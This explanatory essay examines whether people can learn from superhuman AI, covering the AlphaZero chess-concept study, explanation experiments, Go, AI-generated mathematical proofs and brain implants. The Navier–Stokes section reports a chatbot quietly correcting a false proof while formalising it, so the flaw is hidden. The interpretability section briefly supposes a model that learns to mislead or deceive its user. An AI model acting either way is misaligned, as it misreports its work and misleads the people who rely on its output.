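The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players:

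| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last score may be a misprint, since the paper gives player 4's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16. Either way, the group's success rate rose from 25 per cent to about 47.

One concept combined improving White's pieces with exploiting weaknesses in Black's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", solved none of the concept's four puzzles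 before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because Black could defend with a rook. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there.

### How much the grandmasters' scores show

Across 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts it can't be below about 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported. If the lessons had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need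 a larger one.

The researchers describe no control group. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned that these puzzles had surprising answers and begun looking for strange moves. The researchers consider this second possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing some players AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. They made this comparison with early versions of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

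The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something else.

The teachability filter matters more than any of this. The players saw only concepts that another learner had already learned from examples, so their success can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. It also doesn't show that people couldn't learn the discarded concepts, because the learner was an early version of AlphaZero and people may easily learn things that it found hard.

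Chess is also a favourable case because a grandmaster can build a new idea from AlphaZero out of familiar ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it was trained without human games. The ideas are new only in a narrow sense, because the novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games, and a player could know an idea that doesn't appear in that sample.

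Even so, the study is the most direct evidence so far that people can reach the grade of *using* with concepts taken from a stronger machine, though they may do so without *following*. The researchers admit that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete, and that it isn't clear exactly what makes two puzzles examples of the same concept.

### Michie's test

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, thought a machine should be able to pass on what it learns. In 1982 he pointed out that people and machines might represent knowledge in ways that don't match. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes him as perhaps the first person to do so. In 1988 he divided machine learning into three kinds. A *weak* system improves with data. A *strong* system also states what it has learned in a form people can understand. An *ultra-strong* system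 teaches people to perform better themselves.

Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London and his colleagues turned this into an experiment. One group studies examples alone, another also studies the machine's explanation, and both then face new cases without help. The effect of the explanation is

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}}$$

where each *C* is a group's average accuracy. If the groups score 80 and 70 per cent, the effect is 10 points. The measure can also be negative, which many studies of explanation overlook because they ask people only whether an explanation seemed clear. The grandmasters' scores can't supply this number, because nobody tested a group that studied alone.

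In *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first success. Their program learned a rule about how objects were related and wrote it out in logic. People who saw only the examples failed to discover the rule, but people who read what the program wrote could apply it to new cases. So people can easily use some concepts that they struggle to discover themselves, once a machine has found them.

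Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a version of noughts and crosses disguised so that few would recognise it. Players claimed territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. During training, one group also read explanations based on rules a program had learned. For example, a player could win in two moves by creating two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none.

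The researchers expected an explanation to help only if it met two conditions, which they called a *cognitive window*. First, the rules must be simple enough to learn. Suppose a learner has four rule templates, each with three slots that can hold any of three ideas. There are then 4 × 3³ = 108 possible rules, which make 11,664 possible pairs but almost 15 billion sets of five. Second, applying the rules must take less mental effort than working out the move without them. With the two-threat rule, for example, a player counts pairs instead of imagining every reply.

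Learners did significantly better than those who taught themselves when they received an explanation within the window, and significantly worse when the explanation fell outside it. The researchers had predicted harm when people couldn't fully recall what they had studied, and a half-remembered strategy may well be worse than common sense. A correct explanation can therefore leave people worse off than no explanation, and explanations from a higher intelligence would often be complicated.

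Teaching the material in stages may help people learn it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes an experiment in which people learned to merge ordered lists and then to sort. Those who studied explanations made from a program's rules improved their problem-solving strategies.

### When language models write the lessons

Experts had to write explanation templates for these game and sorting trials, and doing so for every new subject would be slow. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to use language models to write the explanations instead. Their 144 participants had to choose the best first test for finding one faulty gate in a circuit. A good test splits the possible faulty gates in half. If eight gates are equally likely to be faulty, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while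 one that separates a single gate from the other seven provides only 0.54. The researchers also tested whether people could apply the idea to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

Forty participants learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated the machine-written explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier trials, so their high ratings did not predict whether people would learn.

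The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this group, those who read the experts' short explanations did better on circuits than those in either other condition. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, since the machine-written explanations were longer. But the researchers found this result while exploring subgroups, after the main comparison had shown no effect, so it needs to be confirmed in a new trial. They could also have missed a modest benefit because the groups were so small. The language models date from early 2025, and newer ones might write better lessons.

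Muggleton's group used controls that the chess study lacked, but it taught things people already knew. Anyone can look up how to win at noughts and crosses, and engineers routinely find faults by halving the possibilities. These trials measure how well machine explanations teach, but they don't show whether people can learn something from a machine that no human already knows.

### New words and models that teach

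The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for such concepts. It mentions the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished commentators. Professional Go players have grown stronger since, but Hewitt and colleagues say that people still don't understand the general concept behind the move.

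Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can already describe anything in ordinary language, if necessary at length. Everyone could describe a house, but conversation would be very awkward without the word, which also combines with others, as in "houseboat". The experiments on memory support their argument, because a name can turn a long description into a single unit. A new name would also discourage people from assuming that a machine's idea of, say, safety is the same as theirs. But Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to name a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and that the concept has to be just within the learner's reach.

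Their own results are about teaching words to models. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another controlled their variety. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, so that people could ask for such answers and see what they had in common. This shows that a model can learn a new word for a human concept, but the idea that people will learn new words for machine concepts is still a proposal.

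In a sequel, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which people saw as unrelated to the original word but which affected the model similarly. An explanation can therefore pass this test without teaching people what the word means.

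Been Kim, who worked on the chess study and the proposal for new words, also wants models to teach more actively. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which she wrote with colleagues, proposes long conversations in which a model works out what its user knows and adapts its explanations, as a good tutor would. This might have helped the grandmasters, who saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but couldn't ask why it had rejected their own moves. This is also a proposal, and Kim and colleagues expect it to be hard to evaluate because each learner's questions change the lesson. Researchers could still use Michie's test by having one group talk to the model while another studied the same examples alone, then giving both groups new problems to solve without help. The method also depends on the model's cooperation, since a model that had learned what convinces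 its user could mislead them more easily. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

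## What happened in Go and mathematics as AI became stronger

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had a few dozen puzzles to learn from. Professional Go players have had ten years with programs that can beat them, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Neither development was a planned experiment, so there are no control groups. But both involve far more experts than the chess study did, and these experts have strong reasons to learn.

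### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, although players learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth, because pressing from a higher line gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

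David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, recalls that one of AlphaGo's moves made players wonder whether the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play had put the chance of a person choosing it at about one in 10,000. The move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Silver's account in a collection of cases where AI surprised its makers.

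Silver says the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge, while Hewitt and colleagues doubt that people understand it. Both could be right, because a player can use an idea successfully without being able to explain it.

AlphaGo started by learning from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. Silver describes how, over 40 days of training, it first rediscovered the *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that people had refined over many centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play. AlphaGo Zero reached human ideas before finding better ones, which may help explain why players could learn from it.

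### Better moves or borrowed ones

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect on professionals using 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program rated best. If those chances were 47 and 52 per cent, the player's move was 5 percentage points worse. The estimates required 58 billion simulated positions, about 10,000 for each move. They also recorded whether each move was new, meaning that no earlier game in the records contained it in the same situation.

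The quality of human play in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

Players may have improved without understanding the game better. They learned from the program that was also used to score their moves, so memorising the openings it rated highly would have raised their scores. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising the study in 2023, attributed about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the rest to moves that differed from the program's choice. That is evidence against pure copying, though a player who departs from the program's move may still be applying a remembered rule of thumb.

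In an earlier paper, Shin and two colleagues found that professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo's games. Their play changed after late 2017, when free programs let them try any position at home and see how the program rated each alternative. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues later studied about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game. Players also matched the program's choices more often, and younger players gained most. Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise, so this result is more consistent with copying than Karlsson's figures are. But players also had the most to learn about openings, because that is where they are least able to calculate the consequences of a move.

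A position that no program has prepared the player for is a harder test of understanding. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program found that KataGo often fails to detect danger to a large group of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. He had reached the grade of *using* with an idea that a machine found, against an opponent that would normally beat him easily. His success also shows that a superhuman program can badly misjudge some positions, so a few of the "mistakes" in the study of professionals may have been good moves.

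### Proofs that nobody could read

Mathematicians faced this problem much earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the question to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that proof-checking software verified. This removed any reasonable doubt, but nobody has found a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

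In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek worked out how far whole numbers can be coloured red or blue without giving the same colour to any three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the longer list, a number with more than 2,300 digits, so they used symmetry and logic to rule out most of them without checking them one by one. The proof still took up 200 terabytes. Anyone with enough computing power can check it, but it contains no explanation of what is special about 7,825.

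These programs worked through cases that people had chosen. AI systems in 2026 find arguments on their own and write them out in prose, so people can at least try to read them.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians started First Proof to test such systems on problems they had solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, they posted ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and didn't grade the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and it was hard to tell how much humans had helped.

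The organisers ran the later rounds themselves and had experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. A team from ETH Zurich won the second round in June with a system in which several chatbots review one another's work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* counted six or seven of its ten answers as basically right. Announcing the October results, First Proof (2026) said that this system, now called ProofCouncil, and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June:

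| System | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |

A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

In June, the systems failed some problems because they never found the one clever idea that the human solution needed, a member of the ETH team explained in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report. On others they took the right approach but didn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubted that the unsolved problems were harder for people. She thought they might be further from anything in the published literature. If she is right, the systems do best on problems close to what mathematicians already know, which should make their successes easier to understand.

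But correct answers were often badly written. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, although every problem had a human solution of 12 pages or fewer. Grading also took a lot of work. Thirty reviewers met for two days to assess at most 50 answers, or more than one person-day per answer.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the speed and pressure of a fluid change over time. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed rising without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

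In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force pushes it within a limited region. Its total energy stays finite, but its top speed grows without bound by time 1. Most people think of the problem as being about a fluid with no outside force, and *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that OpenAI's theorem doesn't address that case. The official rules also list a version with a force, which Howlett calls a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

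About 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page manuscript. Two weeks later, most mathematicians believed the result because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. But hardly any had learned from the proof, a point NPR made in the headline *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones.

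Then, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions and found that they don't match. They explain the danger with an example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot quietly used the right factors, and its Lean proof passed. Someone who knew only this might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

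In OpenAI's manuscript, one lemma controls a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest statement in Lean needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound with a different argument. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the Lean code gives good reason to believe the theorem, but much less reason to trust any particular page of the manuscript. A reader who gets stuck on the manuscript can't rely on the code to supply the missing step.

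### From announcement to explanation

People did begin to explain the proof quite soon. In September, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, rewrote the first half of the construction for human readers. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covered the rest in November. The whole explanation appeared between 8 and 12 weeks after the announcement and, at more than 280 pages, is much longer than the original.

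Its central idea is fairly easy to describe. Part I constructs a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point and speeds up as it does so. This flow almost satisfies the equations, but in a ring around the centre it needs a push that nothing supplies. Part II supplies the push with small, rapid waves. The velocity of a wave averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on the product of two velocities, and that product doesn't:

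$$\langle a\cos\varphi \cdot b\cos\varphi \rangle = \frac{ab}{2}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the wave in two directions, and the brackets mean an average over a full cycle. A wave can therefore push steadily in one direction while the fluid in it moves back and forth. The swirl first strengthens each wave, and then viscosity damps it, so the wave stays in a small region for a short time. The waves introduce smaller errors, and repeated corrections reduce these until only a smooth outside force remains.

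Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they replaced OpenAI's account of the flow's core with a simpler model that makes its choices easier to understand, and they found that some intermediate steps weren't needed. This is good evidence that they could follow the argument, since it is hard to change a proof correctly without understanding it. They also connect the proof's parts with decades of human work on unstable flows and on waves with a chosen average effect.

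Other researchers have started to use the construction in modest ways. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* rewrites an older exact solution in OpenAI's coordinates, and *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) checks tests for smooth flow against the new example. An earlier AI result may have spread faster. In May OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and the company's own *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work.

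### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs.

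OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the larger group of manuscripts that no computer has checked.

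Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that human experts have confirmed. Without one, the small number of withdrawals could mean either that the manuscripts are reliable or that few people have read them closely. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they seem too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of.

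Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

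### What mathematics is for

Whether this matters depends on what one wants from mathematics. The Fields medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that counting theorems is a poor way to measure their success. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

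Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians warned students away from the subject because he seemed to be solving all its problems, and within a few years most people had left, although plenty remained to be done. He had published results much faster than he explained his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explanation, and that field grew. An AI system that proves hundreds of theorems in a month could plausibly drive mathematicians away from many subjects in the same way.

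The mathematician Daniel Litt imagined an extreme case, a library that contains every proof. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that other mathematicians have similar thoughts about superintelligent AI. An engineer who needed a faster algorithm would find Litt's library nearly perfect. On Thurston's view, though, most of the work would remain, because somebody would still have to decide which theorems were worth looking up, read the proofs and find the ideas they had in common.

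Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, asked in *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research* (2024) how a program that proved theorems as well as AlphaZero plays chess would change what mathematicians value. They judge a result partly by how hard it was to prove, so easy proofs would change which questions they respect. For example, one of the October manuscripts claims a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved this result would have received "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). It's unclear how much credit the next person to prove something similar will get.

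Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, is more willing to divide the work with machines. In 2024 he started a project to establish which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. Volunteers and programs answered them, and Lean checked the answers. There were too many for anyone to read, but that wasn't necessary because the aim was to map the implications among all the laws. But Tao has also compared getting an answer from AI to reaching a destination by helicopter, because the traveller misses what the journey would have taught.

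As his comparison shows, people disagree about whether understanding comes mainly from searching for an answer or can come just as well from reading it afterwards. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working towards a Navier–Stokes proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and hoped the work would produce new tools for studying turbulence. Lei and Ren's papers suggest that people can recover at least some of those tools from a finished proof, but people can't recover what researchers would have discovered in failed attempts to find one.

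### Too little time or too little ability

If the backlog comes from a lack of time, more readers and more weeks should reduce it. If it comes from a lack of ability, good experts should remain stuck even with plenty of time and a well-written proof. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first explanation. In September leading mathematicians could get little from it, but by November two people had explained it in full. Bad writing caused much of the difficulty, which also fits that explanation because rewriting a proof takes time.

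People could still be permanently short of time. If each of the 372 families took as much work as the Navier–Stokes proof, which occupied two people for 12 weeks, the total would be nearly 9,000 weeks of work, or about 190 years for one person. Most of the families are surely easier, and 190 specialists could finish in a year. But if a similar batch arrived every month, keeping up would take more than 2,000 full-time specialists, and most narrow fields have only a few dozen. The backlog would grow forever, even though people could understand any single proof in it.

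Secrecy can also cause a backlog. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of modern particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the proof is correct or comprehensible.

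None of these cases involves a proof that people cannot understand, but they are probably easy cases. The models learned from human mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes proof combines techniques that specialists already knew. Buckmaster and Alpöge were also close to their own solution, so some experts were well prepared to read the proof. The Yang–Mills proof is about seven times as long, so it would be a better test if OpenAI released it.

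## Brain implants as a way to keep pace

Two people needed up to 12 weeks to explain a proof that machines had produced in 88 hours. If people are too slow to keep up with machines, making people faster might help. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that connect the brain to a computer and read signals from the brain or send signals to it. He hopes people will eventually use them to merge with AI. Sutton's argument for succession is compatible with this, since the successors he describes could be augmented humans.

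### The case for a faster link

Elon Musk said in an early interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into small corners of the world. He said people could end up in the same position, so Neuralink's long-term aim was "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". In August 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he argued that the obstacle is the slow link between brain and computer. Even a harmless AI, he said, might get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words. If it communicates at terabits a second and people at bits a second, "it's like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit a second in about five years.

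Sam Altman has similar hopes. In a 2017 blog post, he wrote that merging with AI was probably the best outcome available to humans. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which appeared in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's aim as building interfaces that reach the brain "at much higher bandwidth". Another founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that people will need such a device to be more creative and "understand things better" as AI improves.

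To avoid pushing electrodes into the brain, Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres deep, and to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier to detect. The founders say ultrasound can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of human cortex that size contains roughly 30 neurons, so ultrasound alone may not be enough. No existing gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and Blania expects the work to take many years. For now, nearly all the evidence about fast links comes from electrodes.

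The proposal depends on three premises:

1. People are held back by how slowly they can get information out of their heads.
2. Implants can do this much faster than mouths and hands.
3. A faster link would make a person think better.

### From electrodes to words

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Most implants for paralysed people sit in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The person tries to move, and software called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. A very simple decoder for a cursor would be

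$$v = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - b_i)$$

where *v* is the cursor's speed to the right, *r* is the number of spikes a second at electrode *i*, *b* is the number at rest, and *w* is a weight. Engineers find the weights by asking the person to imagine following a target whose movements they already know. Suppose one electrode goes from 10 spikes a second to 30 when the person tries to move right, and another drops from 20 to 10. With weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the cursor moves right at 2 + 1 = 3 centimetres a second. Another set of weights gives its vertical speed.

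Speech requires more steps because there are so many possible words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man of 45 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. One decoder turns the spikes into words when he tries to talk. Two others turn imagined movements of his right hand into cursor movements and clicks. Speech decoders of this kind first estimate *phonemes*, the separate sounds of speech, as *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* explains. A language model then finds the most likely words. If the decoder can't distinguish "bat" from "pat", the language model may be able to use the earlier words in the sentence to choose between them. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the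 patterns of English stored in the language model.

These implants read attempts to speak. In a healthy person, the same signals move the mouth, so the implant would mostly deliver words that a microphone could pick up. Researchers can also decode some speech that people only imagine. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues did this with up to 74 per cent accuracy, and tested a system that decoded nothing until the participant thought of a password. People don't want to send everything they think, so somebody with a very fast link would still have to choose what to send.

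### What implants can write

Writing to the brain is much less advanced. The best-tested use is touch. Researchers in Pittsburgh and Chicago worked with five people with spinal cord injuries, stimulating the part of the brain that receives sensations from the hand. Technology Networks' *Brain Stimulation Restored Touch Sensations Safely Over 10 Years* reports that they delivered 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years without a serious adverse event. The sensations stayed in the participants' hands over time. On average, 64 per cent of the electrodes still worked.

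In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters made of spots of light. Neuralink had not implanted its vision device in anyone by about the start of November 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, notes that current speech implants give the user no feedback through stimulation.

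An experiment on memory comes closer to improving thought. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, in people with epilepsy. They based the pulses on activity recorded in each patient's brain while the patient viewed pictures and later remembered them correctly. Memory scores rose by about a third when patients received these pulses while studying new pictures. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, however, so the pulses may have partly restored normal memory rather than improved on it.

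None of these experiments put an idea into anyone's mind. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why copying even a physical skill would be difficult. A pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would have to suit another person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

### What the trials have achieved

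In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly had reached 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record. The system got 23.8 per cent of her words wrong when it used a 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1 per cent wrong when it used a 50-word one. In a San Francisco trial published the same year, another participant reached 78 words a minute, with 25 per cent of the words wrong.

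Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, then made such an implant accurate enough for everyday conversation. In 2024 they reported that the man with 256 electrodes had used it for more than eight months with 97.5 per cent of words correct. At his own pace, he communicated at about 32 words a minute. In a 2025 preprint on his use of the system at home, the team reported an average of about 56 words a minute over nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours. In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system decoded over 99 per cent of them correctly.

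Others type by trying to move their fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two participants in the BrainGate research programme, the faster of whom reached 22 words a minute. That participant got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Particle.news' *BrainGate Implant Lets Two People With Paralysis Type at Near-Texting Speeds*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) reports that Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute for a similar method.

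Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. By 25 November it counted more than 30, and American regulators had approved a more advanced trial in a limited number of people with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would have a thousand patients by 2026. Other groups also have participants. The trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are all for people who are paralysed, can't speak clearly or have severely impaired vision. The company plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to УНІАН's Ukrainian news report *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

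### Speech and implants in the same unit

To compare these results with ordinary speech, one has to decide how much information a word carries. English text carries about 1.3 bits a letter, a figure that *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* takes from the information theorist Thomas Cover. It is far below the 4.7 bits of a random letter because readers can guess much of what comes next. If a typical word has six characters, counting the space, it carries about 7.8 bits. Then

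$$\text{bits per second} = \frac{7.8 \times \text{correct words per minute}}{60}$$

| | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 160 | – | 21 |
| Willett's speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 6 |
| San Francisco speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 8 |
| Davis speech implant, 2025 | 56 | about 1% | 7 |
| BrainGate finger typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 3 |

The figures for implants are slightly too high, because a reader doesn't know which words are wrong. The Davis row also combines the man's speed in daily life with his accuracy in tests. Other ways of counting give different results for speech, and *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words. By the table's figures, healthy people speak nearly three times as fast as the best implants.

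Cursor control has come closer to normal performance. A common test asks the user to click on one highlighted square in a grid, and scores

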